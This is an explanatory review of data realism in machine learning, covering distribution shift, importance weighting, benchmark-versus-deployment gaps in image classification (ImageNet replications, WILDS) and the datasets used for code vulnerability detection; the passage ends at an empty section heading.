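# Realism of Training Data: Synthetic Data, Industry Data and the Gap Between Benchmarks and Deployment

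## What makes data realistic, and why it matters

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a spam filter, a developer collects emails, labels each one as spam or not spam, and runs an algorithm that adjusts a model until its answers agree with the labels. These examples are the training data. The developer then scores the model by comparing its answers with the correct labels on test data, a second collection not used in training. Deployment, the last step, is the use of the system by real users or in real operations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that research groups use to compare their systems.

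All of this assumes that the examples in training and testing resemble the ones the system will meet in deployment. The statistician Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, suspected that this assumption is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". Developers often have little choice about which data they use. A company that runs a chatbot can see its production traffic, the inputs that a deployed system receives, but outsiders cannot. Companies and institutions mostly keep industry-sourced data to themselves. These are data recorded in their real operations, such as user conversations, query logs and internal code. Everyone else works with public collections or with synthetic data, which come from rules, a simulator or another model instead of from the world.

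Unrealistic data can cause harm in both training and testing. Unrealistic training data make a system worse. An email filter trained on ten-year-old messages, for example, will miss this year's frauds. When the training data are synthetic, the resulting loss of performance on real data is called the synthetic-to-real gap. Unrealistic test data don't change the system, but they mislead people about how well it works. A badly trained filter will get a low score on a realistic test, so its makers will know to hold it back, but after an unrealistic test they may ship it. The two harms often occur together because test sets are usually made by splitting one collection at random. Any flaw in the training data is then also present in the test data, so the score doesn't reveal it.

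### Provenance, context and distribution

Here, a dataset is realistic to the extent that it resembles deployment data in provenance (where the examples come from), context (what surrounds each one) and distribution (how often each kind occurs). These three criteria come from *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026).

A dataset can consist of real examples and still be unrealistic. Suppose a bank wants a filter for fraudulent payment requests. Its staff take 1,000 genuine emails from the archive, half of them fraudulent, and keep one sentence from each. Every sentence is authentic, but the staff have discarded the context that could show whether the request is fraudulent. "Please use the new account number below" may be harmless in a long exchange with a known supplier and alarming in a first message from a stranger.

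The half-and-half mix in the bank's test set also makes the filter's alarms look more reliable than they would be where fraud is rare. Suppose the filter catches 99% of frauds and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest messages. On the test set, 99 out of 100 alarms are right. If real mail holds one fraud for every hundred honest messages, the same filter raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones, so about half its alarms are wrong. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) uses these rates to illustrate the base rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a detector without considering how rare its target is.

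### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. When introducing WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets, the Stanford AI Lab gave the examples of a diagnostic model trained on data from patients at a few hospitals and then used at others, and an animal-recognition model used with new camera traps.

Write x for an input and y for its label. The joint probability of the pair factors in two ways:

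P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, sorts distribution shifts by which factor changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the rule from input to label, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images look different, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

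Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. It fits cases where the label causes the input. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of diseases causing symptoms. An epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input can need a different label. In consumer credit, Hand's field, lenders commonly count a customer as defaulting after three months of missed payments. If a lender changes the threshold to four months, some identical payment records get a different label.

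If someone knows how the data differ from deployment, they can sometimes correct for it with arithmetic. Let p(x, y) be the frequency of a kind of example in the dataset, q(x, y) its frequency in deployment, and L(x, y) the model's error on it. Then

expected error in use = Σ q(x, y) · L(x, y) = Σ p(x, y) · w(x, y) · L(x, y), with w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y).

The right-hand side is an average over the dataset, with each example weighted by w. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

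Suppose a model that sorts customer messages errs on 2% of formal messages and 30% of messages in slang. The test set is 90% formal and 10% slang, so the measured error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. Production traffic is 40% formal and 60% slang, so the same model's error there is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30% = 18.8%. We can estimate the production error from the test set by giving each formal message a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each slang message a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6. This estimate is less precise because a test set of 1,000 messages contains only 100 in slang. Its standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 1,000 messages drawn from production traffic.

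Reweighting also requires knowing enough about deployment to set the weights. In a pure covariate shift, unlabelled inputs from production traffic are enough. If the relationship between inputs and labels may have changed too, someone has to label a sample of real cases.

Reweighting breaks down when a kind of input is missing altogether. Suppose the test set has no slang. The weight for slang would be 0.6 divided by zero, and there are no slang messages to apply it to. What remains of the sum is the formal part, 0.4 × 2% = 0.8%, while the true error is still 18.8%. The general result is in Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. They prove that the weighted average equals the true error if the dataset covers everything that occurs in deployment, and falls below it if not. (For plain error rates the two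 can still be equal, but only if the model makes no mistakes on the missing kinds.)

Fang and colleagues also built a toy task to show how this affects training. Points of two colours lie in four squares, the training data come from the two squares on the left, and the developer has one labelled point from each of the four. Ordinary reweighting still learned a good boundary between the colours in one version of the task but failed completely in another. Their remedy, which adds the few points from the unseen squares directly to the training data, worked in both. Coverage, the extent to which a dataset contains the kinds of example that occur in deployment, is therefore separate from whether those examples appear in the right proportions. Developers can correct wrong proportions by reweighting the data they have, but they have to collect examples of any kind that is missing.

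### The drift argument

So far the harm concerns one system and one score. The drift argument extends it to a whole field, claiming that research steered by unrealistic data comes to favour methods that do not help in deployment. It has four premises:

1. Researchers choose methods by benchmark score.
2. Benchmark data differ from deployment.
3. The difference changes which method is best.
4. Researchers cannot see deployment data, and so do not correct the error.

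A change in how methods rank matters most. A rival to the message-sorting model might err on 6% of formal messages and 10% of slang. Its error rate would be 6.4% on the 90/10 test set, worse than the original model's 4.8%, but 8.4% on the real traffic, far better than the original's 18.8%. A field that relied on published test scores would drop the better method. Such reversals don't always happen, though. If deployment hurts every method about equally, the method with the best benchmark score is still the best choice, as happened with image classifiers on newly collected photographs.

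Hand (2006) examined this using data from 92,258 customers who took two-year personal loans from a large British bank. Hand trained two classifiers on alternate customers among the first 5,000: a simple linear rule and a decision tree, which can capture finer patterns. The tree did better at first on later customers, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer. A bank must wait two years to learn how all its two-year loans turned out, so by Hand's reckoning a model built on those first customers would enter service at about that point. The tree's lead shrank without reversing, but the decline was enough to make its extra complexity not worthwhile. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, a reply to Hand, granted that the early evidence for new methods is often suspect but maintained that the previous ten years had brought major advances in classification.

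*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, is the best-known version of the complaint in security research. It covers intrusion detection, the task of spotting attacks in network traffic. Academics had published a great deal on detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like, yet network operators rarely ran them. Sommer and Paxson blamed the task as well as the data: errors have serious consequences, real traffic varies enormously, and good public datasets hardly exist.

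In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) extended the criticism to machine learning as a whole. In a survey of a leading conference, the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, 148 papers included experiments. Of these, 39% used synthetic data, 37% used a public archive at the University of California, Irvine, and 23% used only one or both of these sources. Only one paper interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from. Wagstaff observed that researchers had competed for years on the archive's iris and mushroom datasets with no visible effect on botany or mycology.

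These counts are good evidence that benchmark scores influenced research, but not that they led researchers to choose the wrong methods, since nobody had tried the rejected methods on real problems. Another reason the error persists, according to Wagstaff, is that reviewers did not ask how much an improvement mattered outside the benchmark, so even a researcher with access to real users had little reason to find out.

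Arp and colleagues systematically checked 30 papers, published over ten years at the four top security conferences, for ten common pitfalls. Sampling bias, meaning data that do not adequately represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and laboratory-only evaluation in more than half. When they put their findings to the papers' authors, 92% agreed that laboratory-only evaluation is frequent in the field, so ignorance of the problem is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

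Arp and colleagues then reran several published systems. One was Kitsune, an intrusion detector that computes 115 features for every network packet and passes them through an ensemble of neural networks. Its test data came from a small network on which researchers had simulated the spread of Mirai, malicious software that takes over household devices. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a boxplot rule, a textbook way of finding outliers, which used only the number of packets in each ten-second window. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets and the boxplot rule caught 99.6%. The simulated infection was so conspicuous that counting packets was enough to detect it, and a benchmark this easy can't be used to judge whether the neural networks are worth having. Arp and colleagues add that the boxplot rule might well miss Mirai in the wild.

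Real data can mislead in the same way. To test Android malware detectors, Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. They then replaced the malicious apps with ones from Google Play. The share of malware caught by one well-known detector, Drebin, fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart, with Google Play's web address among the five strongest signs of a harmless app.

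Such flaws persist in research on newer methods. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) examined 72 security papers on large language models from 2023 and 2024 and found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances. The two surveys use different lists of pitfalls, so comparing them doesn't show whether things have improved. Neither survey counts how often a flaw changed which method performed best, which is the evidence most needed to support the drift argument.

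### The case for public and synthetic data

Defenders of public and synthetic data can accept most of this and still prefer such data for many purposes, most obviously to protect privacy. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, but it can publish records of invented patients. Public datasets also let anyone rerun an experiment, which outsiders cannot do when a company reports a result on its internal logs. Wagstaff accepts this in principle but complains that, in practice, groups split and process the same data so differently that their results cannot be compared directly.

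Real data can also be harder to label than simulated data. Hand's bank had to wait two years for its labels and never learned how the applicants it rejected would have behaved, whereas someone who simulates an attack knows immediately which packets belong to it.

Rare events make the strongest case, I would say, if the arithmetic of coverage is taken seriously.

If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a developer needs ten million real messages to collect a thousand attacks. A simulator can produce them in an afternoon. The resulting dataset deliberately contains a larger share of attacks than real traffic does. Reweighting can restore the true proportions later, but it can't make up for attacks missing from the data. Arp and colleagues list adding synthetic data among the remedies for sampling bias, and note that simulation is the only option when testing an attack in a real environment would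 be unethical. The benefit depends on the simulated attacks looking like real ones, and those in the Mirai data did not.

Synthetic data are also safer to use for training than for testing. A team that trains a model on simulated attacks can still test it on a small set of real ones and see any gap between synthetic and real performance. If the test attacks are simulated too, the team can't check for that gap.

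Finally, artificial data allow controlled experiments. A researcher can recolour images of handwritten digits, change nothing else, and see how a model responds. The Stanford AI Lab calls such datasets important for systematic study, but warns that the lessons may not carry over. One method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset made them consistently less robust on satellite images. The same team also found cases that went against the drift argument. When choosing datasets for WILDS, it left out candidates from autonomous driving, policing and computational biology because performance did not drop much between the two sets of data, or because something other than distribution shift caused the disparities.

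## Image recognition on newly collected photographs

The drift argument's third premise is that the gap between benchmark and deployment changes which method is best. Researchers have tested this premise most thoroughly in image classification. Its two standard benchmarks are ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten. By 2019 research groups had competed on the same test images for almost a decade, often adjusting their models until the test score rose. The scores could have risen only because the models were fitted to those particular images.

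Models might score lower on newly collected photographs, which would mean that people had overestimated them. The third premise requires that people had chosen the wrong models, which would follow only if the models' ranking changed.

### Rebuilding the test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. CIFAR-10's creators had paid students to label images from a larger collection, Tiny Images. Recht and colleagues also drew from Tiny Images and matched CIFAR-10's mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students among the paper's authors labelled the images, and the finished CIFAR-10 test set had 2,000 of them.

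ImageNet's test set took more work to recreate. Its creators had searched Flickr and similar sites for each category, then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick the images that showed it. Recht and colleagues repeated this process with Flickr photographs uploaded in roughly the same years. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images for one category, and at least ten workers saw each image. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how plainly it shows its category. Recht and colleagues estimated the distribution of selection frequencies in the original test set and drew ten new images per category to match it, 10,000 in all.

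Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model's drop in top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's first five guesses, was equivalent to about five years of progress.

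The models' ranking barely changed on the new photographs. The model ranked first on the original ImageNet images came third and the one ranked fourth came first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, so this change means little. The models ranked 21st, 30th and 64th kept their places.

### Why the scores fell

Write S for the original test set and S′ for the new one, D and D′ for the distributions they come from, and L for a model's error rate. Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts:

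L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The left bracket is the effect of tuning models to the original test images, the middle one is the effect of a difference between the two distributions, and the right one is chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one percentage point either way, which is far too little to explain the total gap.

Overfitting to the old images should have left a recognisable mark. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning, so their lead over earlier ones should have shrunk on the new images. It grew. The ImageNet results lie close to the line

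new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

so each point gained on the original images brought 1.11 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Recht and colleagues could not exclude a form of overfitting that costs every model the same amount, though that form would leave the ranking alone too.

The remaining explanation was a difference between the distributions, and a further experiment showed how easily one can arise. Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. One included only images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and average accuracy on it was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. The other used the ten most-picked images in each category, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. On the matched set, it had been 11.8 points lower. The labels were correct in all three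 sets, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the hardest and easiest, roughly the gap between the worst and best post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested.

A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet accuracy drop to the matching step. They compare it to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as rigged coins that always land heads, but about half their next flips will be tails. Ten workers' judgments are likewise a noisy measure of how clearly an image shows its category. Raw Flickr candidates tend to show their category less clearly than ImageNet images do, so a candidate with a high score is more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be a mediocre image that happened to get generous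 workers.

Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, though the two were supposed to match. Correcting for this left 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the average 11.7-point fall unexplained. It also lowered their estimate of the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09), so the growing lead of later models may have been an artefact. The relation remained linear, and a slope of about 1 still gives no sign that a decade of tuning on the old images had been wasted. If anything, the criticism makes the replication stronger evidence against the drift argument, because the fall was smaller than it looked and the ranking held.

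### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far this regularity extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and scored them on data from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) and from different sources (out-of-distribution). For many pairs of datasets, a model's in-distribution accuracy almost determined its out-of-distribution accuracy. A straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. On wildlife photographs from new camera traps, the figure was 88% for models already trained on ImageNet but only 54% for models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, training for longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not above it.

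These fits use a transformed scale because the relation is not a straight line in plain percentages. One of the weaker ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested scored 35.1% on the original images. Their linear formula for plain percentages gives 18.8% for the new images, but the model scored 24.1%.

They also offered a simple model of how the line could arise. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty t, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

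accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

After applying the inverse of Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, to the accuracies on both test sets, the results fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. If the new images are hard enough to lower each transformed accuracy by 0.3, a classifier at 50% falls to 38%, one at 75% to 65%, and one at 95% to 91%. The drops differ in size, but the classifiers' ranking stays the same.

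The argument depends on a single scale of difficulty for all classifiers. Such a scale is plausible for image networks, and Recht and colleagues found that their convolutional networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10. It doesn't exist for the two message sorters described earlier, since one was better on formal messages and the other on slang. It can also fail in practice, as with the vulnerability detectors whose ranking changes on more realistic code.

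The line gives researchers a baseline for judging attempts to make models sturdier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines effective robustness as the distance by which a model beats the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line gives for the model's original score

Suppose a classifier scores 80% on the original ImageNet images and 68.6% on the new ones, exactly what the formula gives (1.11 × 80 − 20.2). Its effective robustness is zero. Its developers then retrain it on deliberately distorted images, and it scores 75% on the original set and 68% on the new one. The formula gives 63.05% for a 75% model, so the retrained classifier has an effective robustness of about 5 points, even though its accuracy on the new photographs has fallen by 0.6 points. The 2020 paper therefore adds a measure called relative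 robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data that an intervention causes, which here is −0.6 points. Of the 204 models tested, few had positive values on both measures and none had large values on both.

### Rankings beyond ImageNet

The rebuilt test sets were meant to be as close to the originals as possible, which makes them a mild test of the third premise. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, instead built a dataset of ImageNet's size that was as different from ImageNet as they could make it. They trained the main architectures developed for ImageNet on it from scratch, and the architectures ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a review of what conclusions benchmark scores can support, reports that six architectures were compared. Six architectures can be ranked in 720 ways, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But these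 are landmark architectures, and the result is weaker evidence for choosing between two models whose scores differ by half a point.

Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, examined a version of ImageNet built by searching web captions without looking at the pictures. ImageNet-trained models did significantly worse on it. They argue that people who choose images by eye favour stereotypical ones, so the original benchmark contains too few of the awkward photographs that caption searches turn up. In the terms used earlier, the original benchmark has real images but an unrealistic distribution. Even here, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the ranking of models stayed stable while the scores fell.

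The best counter-evidence is *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023), which tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, such as sorting camera-trap or satellite images. On several of them, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not do consistently better. For some tasks, data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) helped where a newer architecture did not.

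This is compatible with the line that Miller and colleagues found for satellite images, because they compared two scores on the same task, while Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt compared a score on ImageNet with a score on a different task. A team choosing a model to sort satellite images can therefore put considerable trust in scores on last year's satellite images, and less in scores on ImageNet. The six datasets suggest that some of the work on better ImageNet architectures did not help some practical users. This is a weaker form of drift than a reversal of the ranking, which the datasets do not show.

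### WILDS

*WILDS* (2020) presents ten datasets chosen for their large shifts, whereas the researchers who replicated ImageNet tried to keep the shift small. The shifts in WILDS arise naturally, between hospitals, cameras, countries, years or users. Each example is labeled with its domain, such as the hospital it came from. Some of the datasets test models on domains absent from training. Others test them on groups that are present in training but may be rare, and use the score for the group on which the model does worst.

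The tumour dataset consists of small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, half with tumour tissue and half without. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the data for choosing between models, and a fifth supplies the data for the final test. The hospitals differ mostly in how they stain and scan their slides. The wildlife dataset has photographs from more than 200 camera traps for training and from other traps for testing. Its score is an average over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

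*WILDS* also tested three existing remedies. CORAL penalises a model when its internal features have different statistics in different domains, IRM looks for features on which a single classifier is best in every domain, and Group DRO concentrates training on the domain where the model performs worst.

| Task and score | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Best of the three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
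| Tumour patches, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Camera traps, average F1 over species | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy on worst group | 92.2 (average over all comments) | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Code completion, accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

A remedy helped substantially only on the toxic comments, where it still left a gap of 22 points. On the tumour patches, all three remedies did worse than ordinary training, although results varied by six to eight points between repeated runs.

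A low score on new domains could mean only that the new domains are harder, as with the less clear photographs in the rebuilt ImageNet. The researchers checked this where they had enough data. For a dataset of wheat fields, they mixed images from the test countries into the training set, and the score on those countries rose from 49.6% to 63.3%. The domain shift therefore caused that difference. They could not run this check on the tumour patches.

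WILDS cannot show how common such drops in performance are, because its creators excluded datasets without a large drop. When they split Amazon reviews by product category or date, and Yelp reviews by user or date, many of the splits produced only modest drops. In data on police stops in New York, training specifically on the racial groups and places where models performed worst did not reduce the large differences in performance. The researchers suspected that the records for those groups and places were noisier, perhaps because of biased policing.

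### Where the line breaks

The tumour patches are also the clearest exception to accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on the unseen one. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation only narrowed it. A hospital that chose a model by its accuracy on the familiar hospitals might get an excellent one or a useless one, so the third premise has some support here.

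A second exception occurs with artificial noise. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, a line accounted for only 44% of the variation between models. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together, the figure rose to 93%. Simple synthetic distortions can thus be a poor guide to how models will rank on natural ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better in-distribution accuracy do worse on other distributions.

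Salaudeen, who had co-written *ImageNot*, later raised a more general doubt about accuracy on the line. Models can learn spurious correlations, patterns that help on familiar data and hurt elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test sets contain no shift that would expose such a shortcut, so accuracy on the line partly reflects how researchers have built their tests.

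In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of similar images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They found such groups, some making up more than half of a test set. Average accuracy can hide this pattern. Suppose half the test images show cows on grass and half show cows on beaches. Model A scores 78% and 40% on the two halves, and model B scores 90% and 32%. B has the higher overall accuracy, 61% to 59%, but A is the better choice for photographs of cows on beaches. A method designed to find such groups will probably find some in any large test set, so their existence alone is weak evidence of a problem. Their size and the similarity of the images within them are stronger evidence.

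### Larger models and web-scale training

Most of these results predate today's image models, which are larger and learn from huge collections of web images and captions. Size by itself seems to have changed little. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that alters images by graded amounts, found that larger models in one family lost less accuracy, but they were also more accurate on unaltered images. After the researchers controlled for that, size brought no further benefit (the remaining correlation was significantly negative, at −0.36).

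Training on web-scale data can move a model off the usual line relating scores on the old and new images. Miller and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, on CIFAR-10 without training them on that dataset. Both scored slightly above the line. ImageNet models that were also not trained on CIFAR-10 formed a separate line, closer to equal scores on the old and new images. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on the benchmark's own training set. Adapting CLIP to CIFAR-10, even by adding one simple layer, moved it back towards the usual line.

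On the tumour patches, the large gap of 2020 depends heavily on how people train the model. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reran the original WILDS recipe from scratch and got 96.6% on familiar hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% on the two held-out ones, so the old recipe still fails. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a method that beat earlier ones on this dataset by more than 20 points. In *HypCBC* (2026), ordinary training reached 94.0% on the test hospital, slightly more than *WILDS* reported on familiar ones. Three purpose-built remedies failed to close the gap in 2020, but by 2026 it had nearly disappeared from some laboratories' results, though the test hospital's data had by then been public for five years.

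Progress on old test sets is weaker evidence of how well models handle shifts that those sets leave out. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a text on models that process both images and language, warns that strong performance on everyday photographs may degrade sharply on medical images, charts, screenshots or unusual viewpoints. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI that researchers tend to assume standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment, and disputed that assumption for critical uses.

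The rebuilt ImageNet is still a standard test of natural shift, used for instance in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026). But its photographs came from Flickr and have been public since 2019, so a model trained on web images may have seen some of them. Recht and colleagues could be sure in 2019 that their images were new to every model they tested, but few people testing a web-trained model today can be sure of that.

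## Detecting security flaws in code

Image classifiers mostly kept their ranking when researchers tested them on new photographs. Software that looks for security flaws in code, a task called vulnerability detection, faces a bigger change because its benchmarks can differ from deployment in provenance, context and distribution at the same time. Researchers usually pose the task as a yes-or-no question about whether one function (a named block of code that does a single job) contains a flaw that an attacker could use.

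Existing tools that check code against fixed rules raise many false alarms, and those that run the program miss many flaws. Machine learning seemed to do much better. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) counted 92 papers from 2019 and 2020 that used it to find bugs, and the reported accuracy of some detectors was as high as 95%.

### Three generations of data

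The buffer overflow is a common flaw in programs written in C. A buffer is a block of memory that a program reserves for some data. In outline, a function with this flaw looks like this:

```
read_record(message):
    reserve a buffer of 64 bytes
    n = the length stated in the message
    copy n bytes from the message into the buffer
```

If the message gives a length above 64, the copy runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever the program stores there. Adding one line that rejects lengths above 64 fixes the flaw.

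The oldest datasets are hand-written test suites such as Juliet, whose makers intended it for testing rule-based tools. Each example is about as short as the one above. The labels are certain because the author added each flaw on purpose, but real flaws are seldom so obvious. Chakraborty and colleagues contrast a textbook example with an overflow in a Linux networking program. That program checked the length but made an arithmetic error, and finding the mistake requires working out how several variables relate.

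The second generation consists of functions mined from security fixes. When developers repair a flaw, the project's history keeps both versions of the code. Researchers label the old version of every changed function as flawed, and the new version and the unchanged functions as sound. Big-Vul, one of the most widely used of these datasets, covers 3,754 flaws from 348 projects. The code is real and plentiful, but the datasets leave out most of the program around it. If the code that calls read_record already rejects long messages, the function is safe, but nobody can tell that from the function alone. The labels are also less certain, since a repair often changes functions that had no flaw.

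Executable cases are the newest kind. Each includes a whole program, what is needed to build it, and an input that triggers the flaw. For read_record, that input is a message with too large a stated length, and a memory checker reports the write beyond the buffer when the program runs. The run shows that the flaw is reachable, which a label alone can't show. But such cases are scarce. According to Nong and colleagues, one team worked through about 2,500 sources and 448 publicly catalogued flaws to obtain 23 usable cases. The largest such benchmark they describe, CyberGym, has 1,507 cases because OSS-Fuzz, a public testing project, had already produced the inputs. Running a program also can't prove that it is free of flaws, and some weaknesses, such as poor encryption, don't show up in a run.

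### Precision when flaws are rare

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PrimeVul, a mined dataset of 6,968 flawed functions and 228,800 sound ones, or about 1 to 33. Many research datasets are far closer to an even split. In one widely used set, from the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU, 45% of the functions are flawed.

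Suppose a detector catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound functions. Its recall, the share of flaws it catches, is 90% on any mix. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, depends on the mix, as with the bank's fraud filter:

- 100 flawed and 100 sound functions: 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%
- 100 flawed and 3,300 sound functions: 90 / (90 + 330) = 21%

The detector would have to flag only 0.3% of sound functions, instead of 10%, to get back to 90% precision on the second mix. Flaws are probably even rarer in whole projects, because PrimeVul takes its sound functions from the same commits (recorded changes to a project) as its flawed ones.

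Most papers report F1, which combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This detector's F1 falls from 90% on the balanced data to 35% at 1 to 33, although the detector and the difficulty of the code are the same. Accuracy is no better a measure, because a program that labels every function sound is right 97.3% of the time on PrimeVul's test set, which is more accurate than any of the five trained models that Ding and colleagues tested there. They therefore also report how many flaws a detector misses when its false alarms are capped at 0.5% of sound functions.

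### Four detectors on real code

Chakraborty and colleagues tested four published detectors on real code. They built a dataset called ReVeal from the histories of the Chromium browser and the Debian version of Linux. It has 18,169 functions, 9% of them flawed. They also used the FFmpeg and QEMU set. They first tested each detector as its makers had trained it, then retrained it on part of the real data and tested it on the rest.

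The table gives F1 scores in per cent. The last row gives the scores of a rule that flags every function as flawed, calculated from the share of flawed functions in each dataset.

| Detector | In its own paper | ReVeal, original training | ReVeal, retrained | FFmpeg and QEMU, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 85.4 | 12.2 | 15.7 | 35.2 |
| SySeVR | 85.2 | 10.4 | 30.3 | 56.0 |
| Russell et al. | 84.0 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
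| Devign | 73.3 | 16.7 | 29.9 | 57.2 |
| Flag everything | – | 16.8 | 16.8 | 62.1 |

Across both real datasets, F1 fell by about 73% on average with the original training and by about 54% after retraining. The difference between the two falls is roughly the effect of unrealistic training data. The remaining 54% shows how badly the published scores overstated performance on real code. On the FFmpeg and QEMU set, none of the retrained detectors did as well as flagging everything as vulnerable.

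More realistic training data did not always help. Russell and colleagues had also trained a version of their detector on Draper, a set of 1.27 million real functions that rule-based tools had labelled. That version scored 23.7% on ReVeal, while the version retrained on ReVeal scored 15.2%. Draper includes Debian code, so it may overlap with ReVeal, but Draper's size may also have made up for its poorer labels.

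Part of the fall comes from reimplementing Devign rather than from more realistic data. Devign's published score of 73.3% was measured on the FFmpeg and QEMU set. Chakraborty and colleagues could not obtain the original software, so they rebuilt it from the paper's description, and their version scored only 57.2% on the same data.

Duplication had inflated the older scores too. Before training, these detectors simplify the code, for instance by replacing variable names with VAR1 and VAR2, so functions that differ only in variable names become identical. After this step, 68.6% of the samples in Juliet were duplicates. In the two real datasets, duplicates rose from fewer than 1% of functions to between 9% and 26%. A random split puts copies of the same sample into both the training and the test set, so a detector can answer correctly from memory.

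Chakraborty and colleagues also examined which parts of the code influenced each detector's predictions. In one function that Russell and colleagues' detector correctly flagged, the most influential lines were not the flawed ones. The detectors had partly learned quirks of their datasets, much as the Android malware detector had learned to tell app stores apart.

### Wrong labels and copied functions

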